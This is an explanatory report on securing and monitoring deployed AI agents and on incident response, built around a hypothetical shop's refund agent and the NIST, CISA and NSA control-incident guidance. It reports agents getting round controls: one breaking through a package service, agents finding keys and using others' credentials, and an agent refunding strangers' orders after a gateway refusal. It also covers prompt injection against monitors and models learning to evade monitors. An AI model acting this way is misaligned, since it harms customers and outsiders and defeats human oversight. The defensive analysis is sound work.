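Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Confidential computing decrypts and processes the weights inside a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator can't read. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends confidential computing for protecting AI data in use.

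Attestation can show a payment company what software an agent runs, and it can also control where a model runs. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server. When a machine starts, its main processor and its AI chips produce signed fingerprints of the software they have loaded. The key server compares these with an approved list and checks that the signatures come from genuine chips. If both checks pass, it sends the key in a form that only the trusted execution environment can use. A machine with altered software would receive no key, so it couldn't decrypt its copy of the weights.

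This protects a developer that rents computers in someone else's data centre, but the developer must place much of its trust in the chip maker instead. If the chip's protection failed, whoever controlled the machine might be able to read the weights. Approved software can also contain mistakes, so the developer still needs a bandwidth cap on machines that run it.

### Packages and MCP servers

An agent depends on code its operator did not write, including software packages and the MCP servers that connect it to tools. A harmful update to a package or server can reach every company that installs it, much as the package from Anthropic's tests reached outside systems.

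The shop can reduce this risk by fixing the exact version of each package and recording its cryptographic fingerprint. Its installer then rejects any file whose fingerprint differs. A matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed, so someone still has to decide whether the original was safe. RAND also recommends tools that check containers and their packages for weaknesses and monitor how they behave while running. Delaying routine updates for a few days gives others time to discover a bad one, but urgent security fixes shouldn't wait.

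MCP servers need a further check because the model reads their tool descriptions, so a new description can change the agent's behaviour even if the shop's own code stays the same. If the server runs on the shop's host, the shop can fix its version and keep it inside the sandbox. But another company can change a remote server without the shop installing anything. The harness can compare the remote server's tool list with an approved copy and stop if they differ, but it can't detect changes in the code behind the tools. Narrow credentials and a gateway limit the damage from those changes. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also lists gateways and network segmentation (dividing a network into separate parts) as defences against supply-chain attacks.

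### What isolation costs

Isolation probably adds little delay for a refund agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model. Help Net Security reports that NVIDIA claims minimal overhead for OpenShell on its own Vera processors, but this is a vendor's description, not a measurement. Any overhead would matter more for a coding agent that starts thousands of short programs.

A more serious drawback is that a sandbox can make the agent less useful. If the shop's policy omits the courier's tracking service, the agent can't find out whether a parcel arrived. NVIDIA warns that a blocked action or a missing tool can lead an agent away from its task, as happened with OpenAI's spreadsheet agent in May. So a tight sandbox can prompt the behaviour it is meant to contain. Before launch, the shop should test the policy on ordinary refunds to find out what access the agent needs. When the sandbox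 blocks something, the agent should have a clear way to ask for help.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies* lists common reasons a sandbox fails to start, including errors in a policy file and missing settings for an outside service. An employee in a hurry may fix such a problem by loosening the policy too much. A small company would probably do better to rent a managed sandbox than build one. Sentry is harder to adopt than OpenShell because it runs only on NVIDIA's own servers.

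The amount of isolation should depend on the work. NVIDIA proposes four profiles. An agent that writes code with disposable data needs a restricted network, a record of its sessions and no credentials for live systems. An agent that uses approved services for development work needs short-lived credentials and spending limits. An agent that changes live data, such as the refund agent, needs access limited to each task, independent checks and human approval for high-impact actions. NVIDIA reserves the strictest profile for frontier models that developers test without their usual safeguards. This profile blocks all communications that the operator has not specifically allowed.

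## How are deployed agents monitored?

Gateways, sandboxes and spending limits let through whatever their rules allow, so a fraudster's $95 claim on a real order can pass all of them. The shop will learn of the fraudulent refund only if a system records it and a person or program examines the record. Monitoring includes both the recording and the examining. It provides evidence for later investigations and, if it is fast enough, lets the shop stop an agent before it does more harm.

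### What each layer records

Suppose copy 27 of the refund agent refunds order 20817, the $38 kettle, at 10:14. Each layer of the infrastructure can record a different part of the event.

| Layer | What its log can show | What its log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | The shop's API key, the model version, and the text that went in and out | Whether the harness carried out the tool calls |
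| Harness | The email, the model's outputs, and each tool call with its result | Anything that bypassed the harness |
| Gateway | The token, the order number, the amount and the result of each check | Why the agent asked for the refund |
| Host | Which programs started and which files they opened | What those programs were for |
| Network | Which addresses the host contacted, when, and how much data it sent | The content of encrypted messages |
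| Identity provider | That copy 27 received a token to act for the owner | What copy 27 did with the token |
| Payment service | The original charge, the refund and the confirmation number | Whether a clerk, a script or an agent made the request |

Suppose the agent's reply about the kettle also contained a stranger's home address, and the stranger complains three weeks later. The mail server's log shows that the message left the refunds mailbox, and the identity provider's log shows that copy 27 held the token. Neither log shows where the address came from. The harness's log might show that the order lookup returned two customers' details by mistake, or that a hidden line in the email asked for the address. The shop needs to know which happened so that it can either fix the lookup or search for other victims of the attack.

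The harness's log isn't enough by itself. If the agent can run code on the same host, a hijacked agent might be able to alter the log. The harness also might not record anything unusual if a script sends data straight to an outside address. The host's log would show the script, and the network's log would show the address.

Matching these logs by time is unreliable because several of the shop's forty copies may be handling refunds at 10:14, and clocks on different machines can differ by a few seconds.

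### Joining the logs

A shared trace identifier solves most of the matching problem. The usual way to add one is through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records programs keep of their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, which covers one operation, such as a tool call, from start to finish. For the kettle refund, it would work like this:

1. The harness creates a random trace ID when it picks up the email, and opens a span for the agent's run. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, this span can hold the agent's name, ID and version, the model, and the amount of text the model read and wrote.
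2. When the model calls the order-lookup tool, the harness opens another span with the same trace ID. It contains the tool's name and a number for the call, and it names the agent's run as its parent.
3. The harness sends the trace ID to the tool along with the request.
4. The tool's server writes the ID into its own log and attaches it to any request that it makes in turn.
5. The log store gathers every span with that ID and uses the parent of each one to put them in order.

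The third step needs an agreed place for the identifier. An accepted addition to the Model Context Protocol puts it in a field called `traceparent` inside each tool call. The field's value combines the trace ID with the ID of the span that made the request.

The chain breaks wherever a program drops the trace ID or doesn't record it. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, which documents a software kit for Ruby, guarantees that the ID passes through unchanged but leaves developers to connect it to a tracing system. The payment company may ignore the shop's trace ID, so the shop still needs the confirmation number for that step. Any program that sees a trace ID can copy it, so proof of who made a request has to come from the signed token.

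The trace may also lack the facts an investigator needs most, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the arguments and results of tool calls optional. Unless the shop turns this on, the trace will show that the refund tool ran at 10:14, but not the $38 or the order number. OpenTelemetry also leaves out prompts and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. For live systems where size or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the span. An engineer looking into a slow reply could then see the timings without reading the customer's email.

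TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a vendor newsletter, points out that the conventions also have no field for a person's approval and no way to tie an approval to the action it authorised. If an employee approves a $250 refund, the shop has to record the approval in its own format.

These conventions may change. OpenTelemetry still labels them "Development", and they had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

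Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. This works for finding slow software, because slowness shows up in any large sample, but a company that keeps one trace in ten will lose about nine in ten of the rare harmful ones. It is better to keep every trace that includes a payment or an outgoing email and sample the rest.

### Revealing tampering

An investigator also has to know that nobody changed the log afterwards. Hash chains make changes detectable. A hash is a cryptographic fingerprint of a piece of data, like those the shop records for its software packages. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

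hash of entry 3 = H(text of entry 3, hash of entry 2)

Suppose entry 2 records a $95 refund, and a dishonest employee changes it to $9.50. The text no longer matches the hash stored with it. If he replaces that hash too, the hash of entry 3 stops matching, so he would have to replace every hash to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the last few entries. The shop can guard against both by sending the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes. It can also sign the entries with a private key that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can access.

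*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of logs on a four-step scale. The lowest step is logs that anyone with access can change undetected. The next is append-only logs, whose entries nobody can delete or reorder, followed by hash-chained logs and then signed logs, which an outsider can verify without trusting the system that produced them. Only two of the existing approaches the paper surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

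Even a signed log can be wrong. If a hijacked harness writes a false entry, the chain will preserve it, and the log can't reveal an event that no program recorded. The shop still has to compare logs from different layers and save them before anyone deletes them after an incident.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried to find out what makes monitoring difficult in practice. For a report numbered AI 800-4 and published in March 2026, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One drew 33 federal employees and another 26 outside experts, while the largest had 157 attendees from a NIST consortium. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The team also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted excerpts from both sources by theme. It ended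 up with six categories of monitoring:

| Category | What it measures | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of order numbers it reads correctly after a model update |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Failed calls to the order database |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether employees read refunds before they approve them |
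| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Emails that contain hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | Refunds over $100 without an approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups of customers get fewer refunds |

Attendees reported trouble with logging when the parts of one system run on many machines. According to one of the papers in the review, delays between machines also make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. A shared trace identifier helps with the first problem by showing which events belong together, but it doesn't show exactly what each agent was doing when another one acted.

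Attendees also lacked visibility into systems that other companies run. They couldn't tell what third-party applications would do with their data, and some didn't know which AI services their own staff used through personal accounts, so they couldn't collect logs from those services.

The findings on incentives suggest that better tools won't be enough. One attendee said that customers have no reason to pay extra for monitoring unless they want it. Others saw little reason for companies to report incidents, and described pressure to release products quickly. A company that reports a failure faces embarrassment and legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to others, who can avoid the same mistake. Even companies that did monitor weren't always sure what to do when they found an anomaly.

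Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how common each problem is. They took notes instead of recording the workshops, and their literature review stopped at June 2025, before any of the four incidents described earlier. Attendees may also have come because they were already having trouble with monitoring. The report is most useful as a list of obstacles that people met in practice, and the complaints about partial visibility have become more relevant now that agents call one another across companies.

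### Could an investigator reconstruct what happened?

Nian and colleagues argue that a company investigating an agent's action can hold someone accountable only if its records show what happened, in what context, whether the action complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

Auditors can use a log to check whether an agent followed a rule only if the log records the information the rule depends on. Suppose a shop using an agent requires approval for refunds above $100, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor who finds a $250 refund can't tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries the log contains. The shop should therefore write its rules first and check that the log has every field needed to test them.

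Recording context matters for a similar reason. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves it. A log of only the final email would omit the blocked attempt.

The paper offers three pieces of evidence, all from the research group's own tools. One is a scan of six open-source agent projects by a program that searches code for weaknesses without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, of which the program rated 269, or 44%, as critical. Nearly two-thirds of the findings involved tools that accept whatever input the model gives them. Nian and colleagues reason that software which fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the scan didn't examine the logs, and only 134 of the findings fell in the program's highest confidence tier. Some of the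 six projects are research software, such as a 2023 simulation of human behaviour, so they are poor evidence about the agents that businesses buy.

The second tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took 23.1 milliseconds or less. Aegis also wrote a signed, hash-chained record of the call during each check, so these results are good evidence that detailed, protected logging needn't slow an agent noticeably. They are weaker evidence that Aegis would stop real attackers, who could study it and adapt. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full delegation chain behind it.

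For the last test, the researchers removed the logs. They had several agents write a text together while a program slightly adjusted each agent's word choices, according to a secret key, to leave a statistical signature. In groups of four to six agents, an auditor with the keys could attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers also removed all agent identifiers, this fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Guessing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods' near-zero scores suggest that the test was harder than choosing one agent from the group, but an investigator still couldn't rely on attributions that are wrong about three-quarters of the time.

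The method also requires preparation, because the signature has to be added while the model is writing. A shop that uses a model through an API usually can't change how it chooses words. A signature in the text also doesn't show whether a refund complied with policy. Nian and colleagues say that recovery does not replace good logs. They have not yet shown a complete audit of a working system, and they examined no commercial agents.

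### Rules, statistics and models

Nobody at the shop will read every trace, so a program has to choose the ones worth a person's time.

A rule-based monitor checks for conditions its author wrote in advance, such as two refunds on one order. It is fast and takes little compute, and an employee can see exactly why it raised an alert. It misses anything its author didn't foresee, and a fraudster who learns a rule's threshold can stay just below it.

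Statistical monitors compare current activity with a baseline. If copy 27 normally makes eight refunds an hour and suddenly makes forty, the monitor raises an alert without needing a rule about that type of fraud. It will probably also raise a false alert in January, when people return unwanted presents, and it can miss a fraudster who increases his claims slowly, because those claims can become part of the baseline. Attendees at NIST's workshops didn't know how to set baselines and thresholds.

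A model-based monitor uses a second AI model to read the trace and judge whether the agent kept to its task. It might detect that forty customers described a cracked lid in almost the same words, a pattern that a price rule or a count of refunds would miss. It costs more per trace than those checks, and its answers are less predictable. Because it reads the same emails as the agent, a prompt injection can target it too. If the monitor and the agent use the same underlying model, they may also make the same mistakes.

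OpenAI has used a model to monitor its internal coding agents. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) identifies the monitor as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which examined both the agents' actions and their written reasoning. The written reasoning may become less reliable as evidence as models change. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

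Seven alerts a day is few enough for people to investigate. It is harder to tell how much the monitor missed. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only the problems they notice. A company could estimate how much its monitor misses by planting harmful actions in a test system and counting how many the monitor finds. OpenAI's monitor also examined sessions only after the agent had acted, so it could help staff stop an agent from continuing but couldn't prevent the first harmful action.

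### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alerts if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a large retailer's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day, and one call in 100,000 is harmful. If the monitor detects 90% of harmful calls and raises a false alert on 0.1% of harmless ones, it will raise about 50 false alerts a day and one correct alert every two days.

With an average of 0.5 harmful calls a day, the monitor raises 0.45 real alerts a day (0.5 × 0.9) and about 50 false ones (50,000 × 0.001). Only about 0.9% of alerts are real (0.45 ÷ 50.45). At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take an employee more than four hours a day and turn up a harmful call about once every two days.

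Even catching every harmful call would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 1%, because harmless calls trigger nearly all the alerts. Cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current number would raise it to about 8%.

Triage, or sorting alerts or calls by how much attention they need, can help much more. Suppose only 2,500 of the 50,000 calls change data, move money or send a message, and these include all the harmful calls. The retailer could monitor only those 2,500. It could also pass each alert to a second, slower check that keeps 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones.

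| Arrangement | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor every call | 0.45 | 50 | 0.9% |
| Monitor only the 2,500 riskier calls | 0.45 | 2.5 | 15% |
| Monitor every call, with a second check | 0.41 | 1 | 29% |
| Monitor riskier calls, with a second check | 0.41 | 0.05 | 89% |

These invented figures are optimistic in two ways. If the retailer monitored only the riskier calls, it would miss harmful calls that only read data. The figures also assume that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks use models that flag angry customers as suspicious, the second will confirm many of the first's false alarms.

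The retailer could instead let the monitor block calls automatically. Each real detection comes with about 111 false alarms, so if a wrongly blocked call costs $2 in staff time and delay, stopping one harmful call costs about $222. That is too much to pay to prevent a false $95 refund, but a small price to keep the customer list from being sent out. Automatic blocking therefore makes most sense for actions that could do severe harm or where a delay costs little. Aegis's false-alarm rate of 1.2% would be a serious problem at this scale because it would block about 600 harmless calls a day.

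Fixed rules such as the $100 limit avoid this problem because the gateway applies them without anyone having to judge an alert. But effective rules also give staff even more reason to assume that the remaining alerts are false. If the gateway stopped nine in ten harmful calls before they reached the monitor, the retailer would be safer, but only about 0.09% of the monitor's alerts would be real.

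This may partly explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after the June alert. The models were supposed to attack software, so activity that looked like an attack usually had an innocent explanation, and this activity seemed to have one too. Responders in that position need a way to tell a test from a real breach, such as checking whether any traffic reached an address outside the test. They also need the authority to pause the agents while they find out.

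### Privacy and other companies' logs

A complete trace of the kettle refund contains the customer's name, address and complaint. A log store with traces like this for every customer is a valuable target for thieves, and curious employees could use it to read other people's messages. An investigator would prefer to have everything, but data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR require companies to keep no more personal data than they need.

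The shop can reduce the conflict by deleting text sooner than the rest of the record. It might keep the customer's email for 90 days, and the order number, amount, time and checks for several years. It could also keep a hash of the email after deleting the text, so that if the customer produced her copy in a later dispute, the shop could confirm that it was the email the agent had read. The shop should add a random value to the email before hashing it, because otherwise someone could identify a short message by hashing likely guesses.

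Removing names doesn't always protect privacy, because the times and details of an agent's activity can identify the person it worked for. Summaries of many conversations, such as those from Anthropic's Clio tool, expose less about each person. They might show a shop that complaints about kettles are rising, but not which email led to a bad refund. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established which privacy methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

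The shop has less control if it rents its refund agent from a vendor. The vendor then holds the harness's log, while the shop has only its own gateway, mailbox and payment records. If the agent sends out a stranger's address, the shop can see that it happened but must ask the vendor why. The vendor may be unable to share its log because of promises to other customers, or unwilling because the log shows its product was at fault.

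A large retailer can demand a copy of each trace as it is made, with the trace ID intact and entries signed by the vendor. A small shop usually has to accept the standard contract, but it can compare vendors before choosing. The "Auditability Card" that Nian and colleagues propose would help by describing which actions, stages and policy checks the records cover, how far they trace responsibility, what protects them from changes, and what happens when they are missing. Some laws require companies to keep logs, but that duty alone doesn't give customers the right to see them.

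Whatever the contract says, the shop should make the vendor's agent send its tool calls through the shop's own gateway, so that the shop has an independent record of every refund the agent requests, even if only the vendor can see the agent's reasons. When several companies' agents take part in one task, each company may hold a piece of the trace that it can't show to the others. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how the companies could reach a joint finding without any of them seeing the whole record.

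## What should happen when an agent exceeds its instructions?

An alert is useful only if someone is ready to act on it. The organisation running the agent has to stop it, limit the harm, find out what went wrong and decide when the agent can run again. Security teams call this incident response, and they have practised it for decades against human attackers.

### How ordinary incident response works

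NIST's guidance on incident response dates back to 1991, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses a legal definition of an incident. An event qualifies if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or if it violates or imminently threatens to violate a law, a security policy or a rule of acceptable use.

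The 2012 edition described a cycle that many companies still follow. A talk abstract published by NIST (2026) lists its four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. If a thief stole the clerk's password, the shop would lock her account, find out what he had copied, remove any other access he had set up, and then review how he got in.

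As Nelson and colleagues explain, incidents were fairly rare in 2012, and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition therefore spreads incident response across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover what a company does all the time to prevent and prepare for incidents, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The team should often share lessons as soon as it learns them, without waiting for recovery to end. The edition no longer gives detailed procedures, because they change too quickly and differ too much between organisations.

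### When the AI system is the source

Locking out the thief works because he has no legitimate reason to be in the shop's systems. But the refund agent has valid credentials and a job to do there, so responders may find no break-in to investigate or intruder to remove.

Earlier government work mostly covered harm to AI systems. SecurityWeek reported on an exercise run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, in which more than 50 experts practised responding to incidents that endanger an AI system or the data on it. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop that also considered harm caused by AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports two of the difficulties participants discussed. Isolating one host may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services, and investigators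 may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can respond differently to similar inputs.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for cases where an agent exceeds its instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

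Under the agencies' full definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures the operator set to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The spreadsheet agent's failed attempt to break through OpenAI's package service in May would probably qualify as a near-miss.

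A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and movements of physical equipment. Some of these would already be incidents under the second part of the older definition, since an agent that makes a forbidden payment may violate a security policy. The new term is still useful because investigators might otherwise look only for an intruder and not examine the agent's own behaviour.

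### The ten practices

| Stage | Practice | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit access, use single-use infrastructure and a strict allowlist, and restrict ways for an agent to survive a shutdown |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Score severity, hold drills, and give outsiders a way to report problems |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Define each agent's boundary, and watch the model, harness, host and network |
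| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Attack the monitors in tests, and keep agents away from monitors and logs |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save model weights, environments, logs and rejected tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuild from verified copies, test each control and replay the incident |
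| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell those affected, and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Much of this is established security practice. The main difference is that operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. A canary, such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use, can catch an agent that has done so. If an agent tries the password, the operator knows that it has left its boundary. Operators should also treat the output they monitor as a possible attack on the monitor.

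In another departure, operators should begin or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, although one assessment can cover several runs. The agencies also want operators to use both people and AI systems to test controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should use AI systems to attack the controls only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. Otherwise, a containment test could itself cause an incident.

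### Twelve wrong refunds

Suppose an update to the shop's gateway accidentally removes the check that ties each refund to the order named in the agent's token. The next morning a customer mistypes her order number, and the gateway rejects the refund because no such order exists. Copy 27 looks for a similar order that the gateway will accept and refunds that one, so the money goes to a stranger's card. Its reply to the customer includes the stranger's name and address. By noon, copies 27 and 31 have done this twelve times and paid out $456, just under the shop's $500 daily limit. One of the strangers phones to ask why she has received $38.

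If the shop considers the refunds significant, this is a control incident, because nobody told the agent to use other people's orders. If the gateway had rejected all twelve, this would probably have been a near-miss. The classification would be less clear if the agent had only misread a digit, because that would be an error rather than a way around a control.

The shop first has to stop the two copies without relying on them to obey an instruction to stop. The gateway blocks their calls and the host freezes their processes. The shop should also cancel any refunds the copies have queued, because those could still go through after the copies have stopped.

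The other 38 copies have made no wrong refunds yet, but they use the same model, instructions and faulty gateway. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the agencies recommend pausing similar agents depending on the severity of the incident. A pause would cause little disruption here because employees can handle refunds for an afternoon. Stopping an agent would be harder to justify if customers depended on it every minute. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends drawing up a decision tree in advance that shows what a company can isolate without breaking its live service, and the consequences of doing nothing.

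The identity provider then revokes both copies' tokens and refuses to issue new ones. The shop also has to replace any other credential the agent might have read, such as a password in a file on the shared drive. It doesn't need to replace the payment key, which only the gateway holds, unless there are signs that the agent got into the gateway.

Some keys are harder to revoke because another company issued them. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. It describes a leak at the coding-agent company OpenCode that exposed some users' keys for services such as Anthropic's and Google's. Only the issuer can cancel such a key, and the account holder who must request this may not know about the leak. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. The article suggests that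 companies measure their readiness by how quickly they can list every credential an agent can use, and Saul would have them make that list before anything goes wrong.

Deleting a single-use environment gets rid of a faulty agent quickly, but it also deletes the agent's files and memory, so the shop should copy these first. It should also save the twelve emails, the agent's instructions, the model version, and every tool call with its result. Rejected calls matter as much as successful ones because they show that the agent searched for another order only after the gateway had refused the first.

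The shop can't preserve the model's weights because it doesn't have them. It can ask the developer to keep that version available and to save the developer's own records of the requests. The agencies also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check the analysis. Those models are less likely to share the agent's faults. Keeping this material can conflict with a company's privacy duties and deletion schedule, and National Law Review advises companies to settle those conflicts before an incident.

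### What can the shop undo?

The shop's database now wrongly lists twelve orders as refunded. This is the easiest harm to repair, because the shop controls the database and has earlier copies of it. Restoring the whole database to its state at breakfast would also erase the morning's genuine orders, so it is better to correct the twelve entries individually. Either method depends on backups or records that the agent couldn't alter. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database, and according to IT Brew, its chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

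Refunds are harder to reverse because part of the transaction happens outside the shop. The payment company may be able to cancel a refund that hasn't settled. Once it has settled, the shop has to ask for the money back, and a stranger who has already spent it may refuse. The shop still owes refunds to the customers with valid complaints, so it may pay twice.

A rollback works only when all the effects of an action remain inside the system being restored. An email can't be rolled back, because delivery puts a copy on a server that the shop doesn't control. Even if every recipient agreed to delete the message, some would already have read the stranger's address, and one might have forwarded it.

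Once data has been disclosed, the shop can only reduce the consequences. It can warn the twelve strangers and ask recipients to delete the emails. Replacing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but people can't easily change their home address. Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes would help only if something detected the mistake within that time, and in this example nobody noticed until noon.

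In the agencies' recovery stage, operators also perform a kind of rollback by rebuilding the agent's environment from verified copies of its weights, harness code and tool settings. This removes any hidden access the agent left behind, such as the keys that OpenAI's later agents found in July, but it does not repair harm to other people.

### Does the fix work?

The shop restores the missing gateway check and replays the incident in a test environment with an imitation payment service. One way to do this is to resend the twelve recorded refund requests to the gateway, which should reject them all. Because the gateway follows fixed rules, one replay is good evidence that the check now stops those requests.

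The other way is to give the agent the same emails again and see whether it still tries to use a stranger's order. One replay is weak evidence because the agent may behave differently each time. If it makes the mistake in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a mistake that occurs in one run in twenty, twenty clean runs would happen by luck about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The shop would need 59 clean runs to bring this below 5%.

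Neither replay covers routes the agent hasn't tried yet. A replay of the first attack on OpenAI's package service might well have shown that the repair had closed the old route, but agents found another in less than two days. The shop should also vary the test, for instance by using the number of another customer's order or of an order it has already refunded.

The agencies want operators to confirm, before the agent restarts, that the monitors, logs, allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanism work. Operators should also record the decision to resume and the remaining risk they have accepted.

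An incident during training poses a further problem, because the training process may reward whatever the agent did. Removing the reward may not be enough, because a model penalised only for the misbehaviour that a monitor catches could learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

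### Who needs to know?

The shop should tell the twelve strangers that it disclosed their names and addresses, and tell the twelve customers that the refunds they expected went elsewhere. Data-protection law may also require a report to a regulator. If the shop rents its agent, it also needs to tell the vendor, since the same fault could affect other shops. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to set out these notification duties more clearly.

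When an agent breaks into other systems, the agencies want the operator to notify everyone whose systems it compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target. The operator should share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders. After meeting its legal duties to report to government, it can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to systems.

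Reporting an incident differs from sharing information about risks. In slides published by NIST as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a report as a formal notification to a government authority about a qualifying incident. Information sharing is continuous and takes place among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Sharing a near-miss that falls below the legal threshold for a report can still help another developer that uses the same package service.

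Notification of victims has reportedly been slow. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Parnes, an executive at the security firm Mitiga, cites delays of 72 days, 84 days and about four months. The longest figure is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which the earliest break-in happened in April and the company told victims in late July, a delay of at most about four months. The figures of 72 and 84 days remain unconfirmed.

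Most of Anthropic's delay came before it knew about the break-ins, since it began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have done little to shorten that delay. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. Detecting incidents like Anthropic's earlier would save far more time than shortening the deadline for reporting them.

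### Outsiders, identity logs and prompt injection

Parnes objects that the guidance is written mainly for the organisations that run agents, although the victims may be outsiders. The guidance's scope largely explains this, since CISA says it is meant to cover "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that aren't public. The eighth practice also gives operators duties towards outsiders. But a company that finds an unknown agent in its network, as Hugging Face did in July, still needs to know how to respond before any developer contacts it.

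A self-assessment from SANS, a security training organisation, covers part of this gap. It asks companies whether their response plan says who to call, what to request and what they owe customers if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems. It also asks whether they could switch to a model they control if their usual provider refused to process evidence from the attack. A model with strict safeguards might refuse because malicious commands can look much the same whether an attacker or a defender submits them.

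Another criticism is that the guidance names four layers to monitor (model, harness, host and network) but leaves out identity logs. If someone used copy 27's token from another machine, the shop's host might record nothing, but the identity provider or the service that accepted the token could have a record. The omission matters even though the guidance focuses on testing, because OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials during a test.

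The guidance does address identity. It covers least privilege and revoking credentials, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Practices* notes that the guidance refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. The BeyondTrust article even calls identity the strongest part of the guidance, although the agencies seldom use the word. Operators could easily fix the omission by treating identity as a fifth layer.

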